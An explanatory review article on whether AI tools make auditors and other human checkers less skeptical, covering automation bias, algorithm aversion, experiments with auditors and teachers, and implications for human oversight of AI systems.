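# Does AI assistance make human checkers less skeptical? Evidence from auditing and its bearing on the oversight of AI

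## Audits, professional skepticism and how its loss can be measured

In a financial audit, an independent accountant checks the financial statements that a company's managers prepare and the company publishes. These show what the company earned over the year and what it owns and owes at the end. The auditor gathers evidence on whether they are right and reports to investors. Auditors have worked with software for decades, and the large firms now use AI to review documents, search whole sets of transactions for odd entries and take over routine steps, as Tashkovski and Zdolšek describe in *Auditor’s Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing* (2026). Such a tool can find errors that a tired person would miss, but a person who has one may be tempted not to look. Auditing researchers have tried to find out when each of these happens, and their findings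 are relevant to anyone who uses an AI tool to check the work of another AI system.

### What an audit checks, and who reviews it

Public companies in the United States must file financial statements that are accurate, truthful and complete, according to *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee audits of these companies. The board's general standard for such audits, *AS 1000*, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether through error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to an investor. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, so the auditor does not guarantee that the statements are accurate, truthful or complete.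 The auditor gives an opinion on the statements as a whole, while management remains responsible for them.

Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it $40 million. The auditors cannot retrace every sale, so a junior member of the team might pick 60 customers, write to ask how much each owes, and compare the replies with the company's ledger. If a customer does not answer, the junior looks for a later payment or a shipping record. The junior then records the test, the mismatches and the conclusion in a workpaper, which a more senior auditor reviews.

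Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the standard on supervision, that senior auditor evaluates whether the team did the work and documented it, whether each procedure achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. How closely the senior auditor looks should depend on the risk of misstatement and on the skill of the person who did the test. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, may hand much of this reviewing to others but keeps the responsibility, and must personally read enough of the file to judge whether the important decisions were sound. On a large international audit, a lead auditor may ask one outside firm to supervise another, and then has to evaluate the first firm's supervision.

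The PCAOB's *AS 1220* also requires an engagement quality review by someone outside the team who has the competence to have led the audit. At most firms, that person cannot have led either of the two previous audits. The quality reviewer talks to the team, reads documentation and evaluates the significant judgments, but does not make decisions for the team. The client cannot use the audit report until this reviewer concurs.

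So most of the people who vouch for the $40 million never wrote to a customer. They have a workpaper and can ask some questions, but their time is limited.

### Why the auditor has to doubt

Managers often gain from good results, through bonuses, the share price or a bank's willingness to lend. They also supply much of the audit evidence. The auditor therefore cannot treat their explanations as conclusive, and the PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. Auditors must also question evidence when nobody is lying. An invoice, for example, shows that the company billed a customer but is weak evidence that it shipped the goods.

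Auditors call this stance professional skepticism. The PCAOB defines it as an attitude of keeping "a questioning mind" and critically assessing the evidence and any other information that the audit turns up. In practice, auditors weigh evidence for and against management's claims, stay alert to signs of error or fraud, and do not accept evidence that is less than persuasive. They also have to consider bias, including their own. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, includes alertness in its definition, which appears in *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, a document from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA. The IAASB (2025) has since reinforced the demand for skepticism in revised standards on fraud and on whether a company can stay in business. Under these standards, auditors must consider contradictory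 evidence and challenge management's assumptions for accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

Despite such rules, PCAOB inspections consistently raise concerns about auditors' care and skepticism, according to the SEC's 2022 statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. Nolder and Kadous point out in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* (2018) that regulators often blame bad audits on a lack of skepticism, yet neither they nor the audit firms had determined how to measure or document it. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a tool reduces skepticism.

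### Trait, mindset, judgment and action

Researchers have measured several different things and called them all skepticism. The oldest approach treats skepticism as a trait, a stable part of someone's personality. In 2010, the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published a 30-item questionnaire that scores people on six dimensions: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, self-confidence and self-determination. People rate statements such as "I think that learning is exciting". Other studies measure general distrust of people instead, by reversing a psychological scale of interpersonal trust. In training, some international audit firms gave junior staff their scores on Hurtt's scale and urged the low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in an experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Audit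 Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*.

Trait skepticism scores predict rather little about what auditors judge or do. Khan and Oczkowski (2021), in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, pooled correlations from 14 studies that measured both auditors' trait skepticism and their judgments or actions in a case. After correcting for publication bias, they found no statistically significant association. The correlation was weaker in studies that used the distrust scale or a low-risk case, and stronger among graduate auditors than among experienced professionals. Trait scores are also poorly suited to research on tools, because a stable personality score should barely change during an afternoon's experiment. An unchanged score would therefore not show whether the tool had made anyone less skeptical.

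Nolder and Kadous propose looking at mindset, meaning the way a person processes information in a particular task. People in a deliberative mindset stay open to new information, weigh both sides and take longer to decide. People in an implemental mindset, such as someone ticking boxes, concentrate on finishing a chosen task and tend to overlook whatever seems irrelevant to it. A mindset carries over from task to task until something changes it, but it shifts far more easily than a trait does. An aid that supplies a finished conclusion could plausibly push a reviewer toward ticking boxes, but this is a hypothesis to test, since it doesn't follow from the theory alone.

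An auditor's mindset affects behavior that an experimenter can record. Nolder and Kadous's examples include how many documents the auditor opens, whether the auditor goes straight to the most reliable ones or reads in file order, and how much time the auditor spends on evidence against the client's position.

Mark Nelson's influential 2009 review defined skepticism as indicated by judgments and decisions that reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim is wrong, given the information at hand. Suppose that three replies from "different" customers come from the same email address. An auditor in the right frame of mind first notices this. Concluding that the replies may be forged is a skeptical judgment, and looking up the customers' telephone numbers independently and calling them is a skeptical action. Auditors can fail to notice the problem, notice it but accept an innocent explanation,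 or worry but do nothing because the deadline is tomorrow. Feelings play a part in whether they act. Nolder and Kadous argue from the psychological literature that when an auditor's feelings and beliefs about a risk conflict, the feelings tend to guide behavior. A reassuring report could therefore, in principle, keep an auditor from making a follow-up call even if they would rate the risk as high.

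More doubt is not always better. An auditor who rates every account as risky has shown little understanding of any of them and may not know which follow-up test to run. Demanding more evidence reliably costs money but does not necessarily improve the audit. The most informative measure is therefore whether people find problems that are really there. Experimenters can test this by placing a known error or contradiction in the file, called a seeded error, and counting how many people find it.

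### The human checker in scalable oversight

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, often by giving those people AI help. For example, one model might write a long program and a second model list its likely faults before a person decides whether to accept the program. In another design, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Much like an audit reviewer, the person in these arrangements did not do the work, could not redo all of it in the time available, and decides largely from a record that somebody or something else prepared. The likeness is closest where an auditor supervises a specialist, such as an engineer or an actuary, in a field the auditor does not know. The auditor does not need the specialist's expertise, but the PCAOB requires them to evaluate whether the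 specialist's findings fit the other evidence and their own understanding of the company, and to do further work when the findings contradict the company's claims.

### Errors of reliance, and trust that a tool has earned

A commission error is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. For example, software that extracts end dates from a company's leases might report that a lease ends in 2031 when the contract gives 2036, and the auditor copies 2031 into the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The software might flag twelve unusual leases but overlook a thirteenth, which the auditor then never opens. Both errors can come from automation bias, which is using a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning, sometimes because it came from a computer (algorithm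 aversion).

Less checking is not by itself evidence of either failure. Someone who stops redoing a calculator's sums has lost no useful skepticism and can use the time for a question the calculator cannot answer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the goal appropriate reliance, meaning that the person steps in when the output is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. They treat this as more demanding than error detection alone, because an overseer who overrules good outputs adds errors. At best, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

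An experimenter therefore has to observe people both when the tool is right and when it is wrong. If auditors accept 95% of its correct conclusions and 20% of its wrong ones, they are discriminating well, even if they spend little time on it. If they accept 95% of both, they are not discriminating at all. Auditors can also fall between these two cases. Tashkovski and Zdolšek summarize a 2026 experiment by Dierckx and colleagues in which auditors could tell good generative-AI recommendations from poor ones, but relied more on the poor ones when the AI's reported accuracy was high. High reported accuracy is a fair reason to expect the next output to be right, but a much weaker reason to accept an output that contradicts the documents the auditor has.

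### Compared with what?

A finding that auditors "rely too much on AI" is incomplete unless the reader knows the baseline. Experiments use at least three baselines, and readers can easily misapply a conclusion based on one to another.

An audit firm deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to compare people who have the tool with people who don't, on the same file with the same errors in it, and count all the errors found, whether by the person or the tool. This comparison shows whether the tool helps overall, but it doesn't separate the effects of how well the tool itself finds errors, the time it saves, and any change in how hard the person looks. The total can rise even if the person finds fewer errors.

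Comparing a tool with a human colleague can show whether the loss of skepticism is specific to machines. Reviewers also rely on juniors they trust. If they accept wrong conclusions from a junior as often as from a program, the problem is in how they review other people's work, and replacing the program with a person would not fix it. This comparison is difficult because real tools and colleagues differ in many ways at once. They make different kinds of mistakes and write in different styles, and a colleague can show embarrassment.

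The cleanest design gives every participant the same memo, but tells half of them that a human specialist wrote it and half that an AI system did. Any difference between the groups then comes from their beliefs about the source. Because the memo is identical, the experiment cannot show whether having such a tool helps. It also cannot show, on its own, whether the more doubtful group is behaving better, since discounting the memo is sensible only if the memo is wrong. To draw any conclusion about skepticism, the experimenter needs to test both a correct memo and an incorrect one.

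Results measured against these baselines can differ without contradicting each other. Auditors might trust work less when it is labelled as AI-generated than when it is labelled as human, accept the AI's mistakes more often than they would have made the same mistakes themselves, and still leave fewer errors in the accounts than if they had worked alone.

### Counting the errors that remain

An example shows how that last combination is possible. An auditor working alone on a file with 100 errors finds 70 and misses 30. With a tool that finds 90, an auditor who accepts all of its correct flags has ten errors left to find without its help. The share of those ten that the auditor finds is the conditional detection rate, which is the rate to use in judging whether a tool has made someone less alert.

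Suppose there are 100 errors, and an auditor working alone finds 70 of them. A tool finds 90, leaving 10 for the auditor to find. If the auditor still finds 70% of those, 3 errors remain. If the auditor has become much less skeptical and finds only 20%, 8 remain. The loss of skepticism accounts for 5 of those 8, but 8 is still far fewer than the 30 that would remain without the tool. If a weaker tool finds only 60 errors and the auditor finds 20% of the rest, 32 remain, which is worse than using no tool.

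| Errors the tool finds | Errors the tool misses | Left if the human finds 70% of the misses | Left if the human finds 20% of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 30 | (does not apply) |
| 90 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 60 | 40 | 12 | 32 |

In general, let *a* be the share of errors that the tool finds, *h* the share that the person finds unaided, and *h′* the conditional detection rate. The share of errors left is

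(1 − *a*)(1 − *h′*)

and the unaided person leaves 1 − *h*. The tool reduces the number of errors when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which means when

*a* > 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *h′*).

With *h* = 0.7 and *h′* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Because the person has largely stopped looking, the tool is worth having only if it finds more than 62.5% of the errors, and below that it does net harm.

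If the person stops looking completely, *h′* is zero and the break-even point rises to *h*, here 70%. On these assumptions, as long as the person accepts the tool's correct flags, the tool can reduce the total number of errors found only if it finds fewer than the person would have found alone. Even with a weaker tool, modest vigilance can be enough to break even. With the tool that finds 60 errors, the auditor has to catch only 25% of the errors it misses.

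The assumption about correct flags matters a great deal. Suppose that the auditor stays fully alert to the strong tool's misses but wrongly dismisses 30 of its 90 correct flags. Those 30 errors remain, along with the 3 that nobody found, for a total of 33, which is slightly more than if the auditor had worked alone. Distrust of a good tool can therefore leave more errors than complacency does. The formula also omits the time people lose on false alarms, and it treats all errors as equally serious, although an auditor would rather miss eight misdated invoices than one concealed fraud.

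The riskiest assumption is in the 70% figure, which treats the errors a tool misses as a random sample of all errors. They may instead be the ones that people also find hard. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and the unaided auditor finds 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. That gives 54 plus 16, or 70 as before. Now suppose the tool finds all the obvious errors and 30 of the subtle ones, again 90 in total. The remaining 10 are all subtle, so an equally alert auditor finds 4 of them. The conditional detection rate is 40%, and a researcher who compared it with the original 70% would wrongly report a collapse in skepticism. The reverse can also happen, if the software misses errors that any person would see.

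Researchers can correct for this by comparing assisted and unaided people on the same errors, the ones the tool missed. In this example both groups would score 40%, and the apparent loss would disappear. The comparison requires knowing every error in the file, which in practice means seeding errors in an experiment, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a live audit. Good tools make the comparison even harder because they miss few errors. An experimenter who wants enough data will be tempted to use a tool that fails more often than a real one would, and participants who see it fail repeatedly may become more watchful than they would be at work.

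## When auditors accept a tool's wrong conclusion

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring in cockpits, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what people did when the computer was wrong. In one experiment, volunteers flew a simulated flight with gauges that were always accurate. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges, alerted the volunteers to events and recommended actions. It was highly reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, volunteers with the computer were more likely to miss the event than those with only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, they often took it, even though it contradicted the gauges and their training. The distinction between omission errors, like the first kind, and commission errors, like the second, comes from this work.

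Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. This is narrower than trusting the computer too much. If an auditor reads a lease, misunderstands the renewal clause and so agrees with the software's wrong end date, that is an ordinary mistake unless the software's date led the auditor to read or think less than they otherwise would have. Some later definitions are looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, describes the bias as relying too much on automated output "while discounting contradictory information", which a person can do even with all the evidence in front of them.

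The lease example also shows how a cue could replace a search. Without the software, the auditor has to open the contract to find the date. Once the software shows a date on the screen, opening the contract becomes an extra step that takes several minutes and nearly always confirms what the software found, so an auditor can drop it without ever deciding to trust the software.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes a fuller account of why checkers miss errors from survey research, where a checker reviews the code that someone else has given to a respondent's answer. Checkers save mental effort and use rules of thumb. They go easier on a source they like or think competent, and they expect a suggestion to have some logic behind it, so they can miss a random error. Most of this would apply equally to a colleague's suggestion. A machine makes things worse only if checkers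 think it more competent or logical than the colleague, or if its answers are harder to check.

Standard setters already treat the bias as a risk in audits. *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), includes guidance on overreliance on the auditor's own automated tools and on information from the client's systems. The client's systems are easy to forget because a list of overdue invoices from the client's billing software can look as neutral as the output of the auditor's own program, even though the client's staff entered the data and chose the settings.

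### The same work from a tool and from a colleague

The flight experiment compared people with and without a computer, whereas Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, compared a computer with a colleague. Auditors had to rely on the same piece of audit work, carried out by either an automated tool or a member of their team, and they were less skeptical of it when it came from the tool. Peters had predicted this from the aviation account, expecting the auditors to use the tool's cue in place of their own search.

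The experiment was part of Peters's doctoral research, and Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions* describes the result as being about structured audit tasks. A structured task has set steps and a fairly clear right answer, like matching invoices to shipping records. People may reasonably expect software to make fewer mistakes on such work than a tired junior auditor, so part of the drop in skepticism could be sensible. The result is also a poor guide to how auditors would treat a program's opinion on a five-year sales forecast, because there are no such records to check the forecast against.

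Peters then tested a remedy. Some auditors were put in a counterarguing mindset, which means they were primed to generate objections to what they read, and this reduced the effect of automation on their skepticism. The result fits the proposed mechanism, because someone who has just thought of a reason why the invoices might not match can settle the question only by checking the documents. The remedy is easy to apply, since it changes neither the tool nor the staff. A possible drawback is that auditors who look for objections will also object to some correct work, and an audit firm would want to know how often that happens before using the remedy on every file.

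Peters also tested whether the loss of vigilance spilled over to work that no program had touched, and found no evidence that it did. This is some evidence against the idea that automation puts people in a box-ticking mindset, which should have carried over to the next task. The result fits better with the idea that auditors save effort on the particular item the tool has already answered. Still, one experiment can easily miss a small spillover. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, have proposed testing for one again with generative AI, on the theory that it lowers auditors' motivation.

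People can take less care when they share work with a colleague than when they share it with a machine. *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* describes an experiment with accounting students standing in for inexperienced auditors. Some did a task alone, some shared it with a technological tool and others shared it with a colleague. Those who shared it with a colleague performed significantly worse than the other two groups, apparently because they were less engaged with the work.

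The two experiments may conflict because they gave people different tasks. Peters's auditors relied on finished work, while the students did one part of a job and left another part to someone else. Leaving work to a partner is a familiar problem in groups, and people may do it less with a program. Auditors may also do less with any test they inherited than with one they developed themselves. Li, Gold and colleagues examined this possibility in an experiment announced by NC State (2025).

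### A tool's reputation and the boss's wishes

Who auditors work for affects how they use a tool, and an experiment on goodwill shows one way this can happen. When a company buys a business for more than its identifiable net assets are worth, it records the excess as goodwill. If the business is later worth less than its value in the accounts, the company has to write the goodwill down, which reduces its profit. Managers therefore have a motive to estimate its value generously, and the estimate depends on assumptions about the future that are hard to disprove.

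Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which researchers gave such a case to 84 external auditors. Management had concluded that no write-down was necessary, but the researchers had put errors and inconsistent assumptions in the file that implied management's value was too high. They told some auditors that the engagement partner thought previous audits had been too skeptical, and others that the partner thought they had not been skeptical enough. They also varied whether the auditors believed their analytics tool was more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

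| What the partner thought of earlier audits | Effect of believing that the tool was more sophisticated |
|---|---|
| Too skeptical | Auditors gave too much weight to evidence for the partner's preferred, gentler conclusion |
| Not skeptical enough | None |

The tool's reputation mattered only when the partner wanted less skepticism. The researchers think a sophisticated tool made auditors expect a better evaluation from the partner if they reached the conclusion the client wanted. They call this a halo effect, where a good impression of one thing influences judgments about something else. The effect disappeared when the partner worried about missed misstatements, which the researchers think happened because the auditors then cared most about avoiding a loss.

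This failure differs from the one in the cockpit. The auditors had a reason to go easy on the client before they considered the tool, and its reputation seems to have made that choice easier to defend. The experiment was small, with 84 people, or 21 per group if split evenly, and the researchers recruited them through one author's professional network. The absence of an effect in the second row is therefore less certain than it looks. Their advice still seems sound. They advise firms to be careful about how they promote new tools to staff, and to train auditors to tell which characteristics of a tool are relevant to a judgment. For example, a tool's error rate on goodwill cases is relevant, but the size of the firm's investment in it isn't.

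The idea that auditors rely on a tool because its answer is easy to defend long predates generative AI. Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors’ reliance on expert system output*, studied auditors who had the output of an expert system, a program built on the knowledge of human specialists, while evaluating a bank's loan-loss reserve, the money set aside for loans the bank does not expect borrowers to repay. Swinney drew on psychologist Philip Tetlock's observation that people who have to answer for a decision often choose whatever their audience is likely to accept. By this reasoning, output based on experts' knowledge should seem acceptable to an auditor's superiors, and negative output even more so because accounting firms are conservative.

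As predicted, the auditors relied too much on the expert system, and more so when its output was negative than when it was positive. This is probably less harmful to investors than the reverse, because undue pessimism about a bank's loans makes its profits look too low, while undue optimism can hide losses until the bank is in trouble. But the auditors' greater reliance on negative output doesn't show that they had checked it. If they relied on it because a cautious answer is easier to defend, they would have relied on it just as much when it was wrong.

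### Teachers and harsh grades

The largest experiment on this question with professionals took place outside auditing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked working teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that had already been given a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was labeled as coming from a human or from AI and, independently, whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They had registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterward.

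The news site Silicon Canals, which gives the number of teachers as 1,339, describes one version of the task. The screen showed four of the five parts of the student's answer ticked as correct. That made the work worth eight points, but the score was five, so teachers had all the information they needed to see the mistake.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the objectively correct one. When the original score was too harsh, that distance was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label. This does not mean that 22% more teachers accepted the wrong score. For example, if teachers who thought a colleague had given the five raised it to seven on average, they would be one point short of the correct mark of eight, and teachers who thought an AI had given it would raise it to about 6.8. That difference is small for one exercise, but it could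 matter to a student whose work was all first marked by the same software.

When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that the label's effect depended on what teachers believed about the source. In the harsh case, teachers credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility, and these beliefs statistically accounted for over half of the label's effect. In the lenient case, they credited it with less and corrected more strictly. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could only measure the beliefs. A teacher who had already decided to keep the harsh score might have rated the AI as capable in order to justify that choice.

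Swinney's auditors also relied more on a machine when its conclusion was negative, and two such results, 27 years apart and in different professions, are at least suggestive. Perhaps people take severity as a sign of rigor. If so, a machine's authority would do least harm when a tool wrongly reports that nothing is the matter, which is the error audit regulators worry about most. The evidence for this is thin, however. The Greek result shows only that teachers treated lenient AI and lenient humans alike, and they could have been too easy on both. Unlike auditors, teachers also have no client hoping for a favorable result.

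The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Organizations would often pick such people to supervise their AI. What the teachers said about AI was also a poor guide to how they treated its grades, as the title of Dolan's (2026) article indicates: *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, concludes that telling people that AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training has to show them how and when their own judgment is likely to fail.

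### When disagreeing takes more work

Rejecting a suggestion usually takes more work than accepting it with one click, because the checker has to find the right answer. Beck and colleagues tested whether this extra work affects people's judgments, in an experiment with 2,784 people from an online panel. Participants checked ten suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers varied whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether good performance earned a bonus.

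Participants who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Participants skeptical of AI found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favored automation relied on it too much.

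This can be reconciled with the Greek findings. Teachers as a group could say they distrusted AI and still defer to a harsh AI grade, while the more enthusiastic people within a group deferred more than the rest. The technologically confident teachers resemble Beck's automation enthusiasts in that respect. But the participants' attitudes were not assigned, and skeptical people may differ in other ways, such as how patiently they read tables. Making someone more skeptical of AI might therefore not make them better at reading emissions reports.

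The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias. The experiment is good evidence that effort affects whether people correct an AI system. But Beck and colleagues did not vary the source of the suggestions, so it cannot show that people would have corrected a person's suggestions more readily.

The effort problem is probably worse in an audit than in the experiment. An auditor who agrees with a tool can sign off, while one who disagrees may have to run another test, document the reasons and have an unpleasant conversation with the client's finance director.

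Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people who label data from scratch tend to make scattered errors, whereas people who correct a machine's labels leave more systematic ones. If several people see the same suggestions, they may agree because they share the machine's mistake, which makes the data look better than it is. Audits have the same weakness, because a second reviewer who sees the tool's conclusion beforehand is not a fully independent check on the first reviewer.

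It is uncertain how far results from an online panel apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them. Some studies did find the bias in experts doing realistic work, but their evidence was much weaker. Crowdworkers want to finish quickly, so some of what looks like deference to AI may be haste. The auditors and the Greek teachers were professionals, so their results are harder to dismiss for this reason, although no real student or investor depended on their answers.

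### Deferring to the tool or failing to look

Mosier and Skitka's definition concerns people's failure to search for information, but experiments that change a label mostly record the final judgment. They may therefore show deference to a source without showing whether anyone stopped looking. If an AI gives a piece of work five marks and a teacher raises the mark only to six when the ticks add up to eight, the teacher may never have added them up. The teacher may also have reached eight and supposed that the AI had noticed another fault.

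*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong automation bias. The weak form resembles complacency and plausibly involves negligence by the operator. In the strong form, people place too much trust in the system and defer to it as an authority on what is true.

Some invented numbers show why the final judgments cannot settle the matter. Let *s* be the share of auditors who open the decisive document, and *d* the share of those who accept the tool's wrong conclusion anyway. If everyone who doesn't open the document accepts the conclusion, the share who accept it is

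(1 − *s*) + *sd*.

Suppose that when a colleague's name is on the memo, 60% of auditors open the document and 10% of those defer to the memo. If everyone who doesn't open the document also accepts the error, the total acceptance rate is 46%. When the memo is labeled as an AI's work, the rate rises to 55%. This could be because only 50% now open the document, with the same 10% of them deferring, or because 60% still open it but 25% of them defer. Requiring everyone to open the document would cut acceptance to 10% in the first case but only to 25% in the second.

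The objection is right on this point about the Greek experiment. The evidence was on the screen, and the researchers found that belief in the algorithm's ability explained the result, which sounds more like deference than a failure to look. Peters's remedy fits a failure to look better, since generating objections should send people back to the evidence, but it might also work by giving auditors the confidence to act on doubts they already had.

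In the emissions task, some participants may also have seen that a number was wrong but left it because correcting it was tedious. In auditing terms, they would have made a skeptical judgment but not taken skeptical action. An easier way to enter corrections might help them, but reading more or trusting the AI less would not.

People can put less effort into checking because an AI seems confident, even while they undervalue its predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this, from an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information, yet they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An auditor who behaved this way would probably report plenty of doubts about AI, and so would be hard to identify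 from a questionnaire about trust.

An experimenter can separate these failures only by recording how auditors search for information as well as what they conclude. Holmstrom and Peters propose timing how long auditors spend on each piece of information in a case about loan losses. Some problems in the case are easy to see, but an auditor can find others only by connecting several facts, such as returns on a type of property and trends in the region where it stands. An auditor who catches only the first kind has looked at the file without thinking hard about it, but would seem diligent if the experimenter recorded only which documents the auditor opened.

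## When auditors discount a tool's correct warning

Auditors can also trust a tool too little. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a computer's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. In a 2009 study by Önkal and colleagues, a stock-price forecast influenced people less when they thought a computer model had produced it. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people still preferred human predictions of students' performance after seeing feedback that an algorithm's predictions were more accurate.

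An auditor often has to choose between two figures, one from the client and one from the audit firm's own specialists or software, and giving less weight to one means giving more to the other. An auditor who dismisses the software's warning about a bank's bad loans therefore ends up believing the bank's managers, whose claims the auditor is there to question, even though doubting a computer can look like healthy skepticism.

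### The same warning from a person and from an AI

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors do this. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They evaluated a bank's loan-loss reserve, the same kind of estimate that Swinney gave to auditors in the 1990s.

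The size of the reserve depended on the value of the property that borrowers had pledged as collateral. Prices had risen since the last appraisals, and everyone agreed that the values needed updating, but the audit firm's specialist thought the bank had raised them too much. The specialist had looked at three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two most aggressive. The specialist calculated that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred to change nothing.

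Some auditors read that the firm's human valuation specialists had produced this evidence, and others read that the firm's AI system had. The evidence was identical, and the case materials described the two sources as equally accurate and reliable.

The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, the bank uniformly applied detailed market data, which the published paper calls relatively objective inputs. In the other, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment, drawing on recent sales, conversations with brokers and similar information. Both versions produced the same values and left the same room for bias, since a manager can also skew the market-data version by picking a favorable index.

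| How the bank updated its values | Average adjustment after a human warning ($ million) | Average adjustment after an AI warning ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective inputs | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Subjective inputs | 22.13 | 19.94 |

The source of the warning made no statistically significant difference when the bank's inputs were subjective. When the inputs were objective, auditors who got the warning from the AI proposed an adjustment $8.6 million (43%) smaller.

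The auditors thought more highly of the bank's evidence when its inputs were objective, whoever had given the warning. But this higher opinion was associated with a smaller adjustment only when the warning came from the AI. The AI label therefore seems to have made auditors more willing to act on the bank's evidence without making that evidence look any stronger.

This result depends on excluding 29 people who had misidentified the source of the warning or the bank's method. With them included, the interaction between source and inputs is no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the auditors had worked with AI on an audit, so some of the discount may have been a reaction to an unfamiliar technology. The experiment shows that auditors treated the same evidence differently depending on where it came from. The bank's choice of indices looks biased, but nobody knows the right size of the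 reserve, so the experiment cannot show that $28 million was the correct adjustment.

### Explanations, learning systems and control

Auditors may have discounted the AI because they couldn't see how it had reached its figure. Commerford and Holman (2022) tested this with 98 audit managers in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*. An insurer had reserved $560 million for claims, and the audit firm's specialist thought it needed $588 million. The two disagreed about how far travel, and with it car accidents, would recover after the pandemic. Some managers got a brief memo from the specialist, and others got the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

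After the brief memo, managers proposed an average adjustment of $19.20 million if the specialist was human and $12.76 million if it was an AI system. After the detailed memo, the gap closed, with averages of $15.74 million for the human and $16.66 million for the AI. Reliance on the AI rose by $3.9 million and reliance on the human fell by almost as much, though neither change is statistically significant on its own. If the pattern is real, it complicates this whole line of research, because auditors may accept a thin memo from a human specialist simply because an expert wrote it. In that case, the human baseline is too high, and some of the apparent aversion to AI is undue deference to people.

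Besides explanations, being told that a tool learns from new data can change auditors' opinion of it. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) gave 100 auditors a case about an oil and gas company that had written $13.2 million off the value of a drilling patent. The estimate from the audit firm's software implied a further write-off of $10.5 million. The researchers described the software either as a learning algorithm that adapts to new data or as a static one with fixed rules. When forecasts of gas prices diverged widely, auditors proposed adjustments of $6.59 million with the learning algorithm and $4.97 million with the static one. When the forecasts were steadier, they proposed $5.74 million with the learning algorithm and $6.73 million with the static one.

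Those differences are small and neither is significant by itself, though their interaction is significant on a one-tailed test. A second experiment, with 145 business graduates, gives the finding more support. They estimated the patent's value themselves and then saw an estimate from the software that was 20% lower. Under high uncertainty, they moved further toward the software's estimate if they thought it could learn. A learning system is usually harder to inspect than one with fixed rules, so opacity alone can't explain people's reluctance to rely on software. The participants had no record of either system's performance and relied on the description.

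In *Control issues* (2024), Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues examined whether auditors rely on an AI differently when they provide some of its input. This control might make auditors more comfortable with the tool, but if an auditor enters the client's own growth forecast, the result is no longer an independent check on that forecast.

### Auditors who feel their skills are out of date

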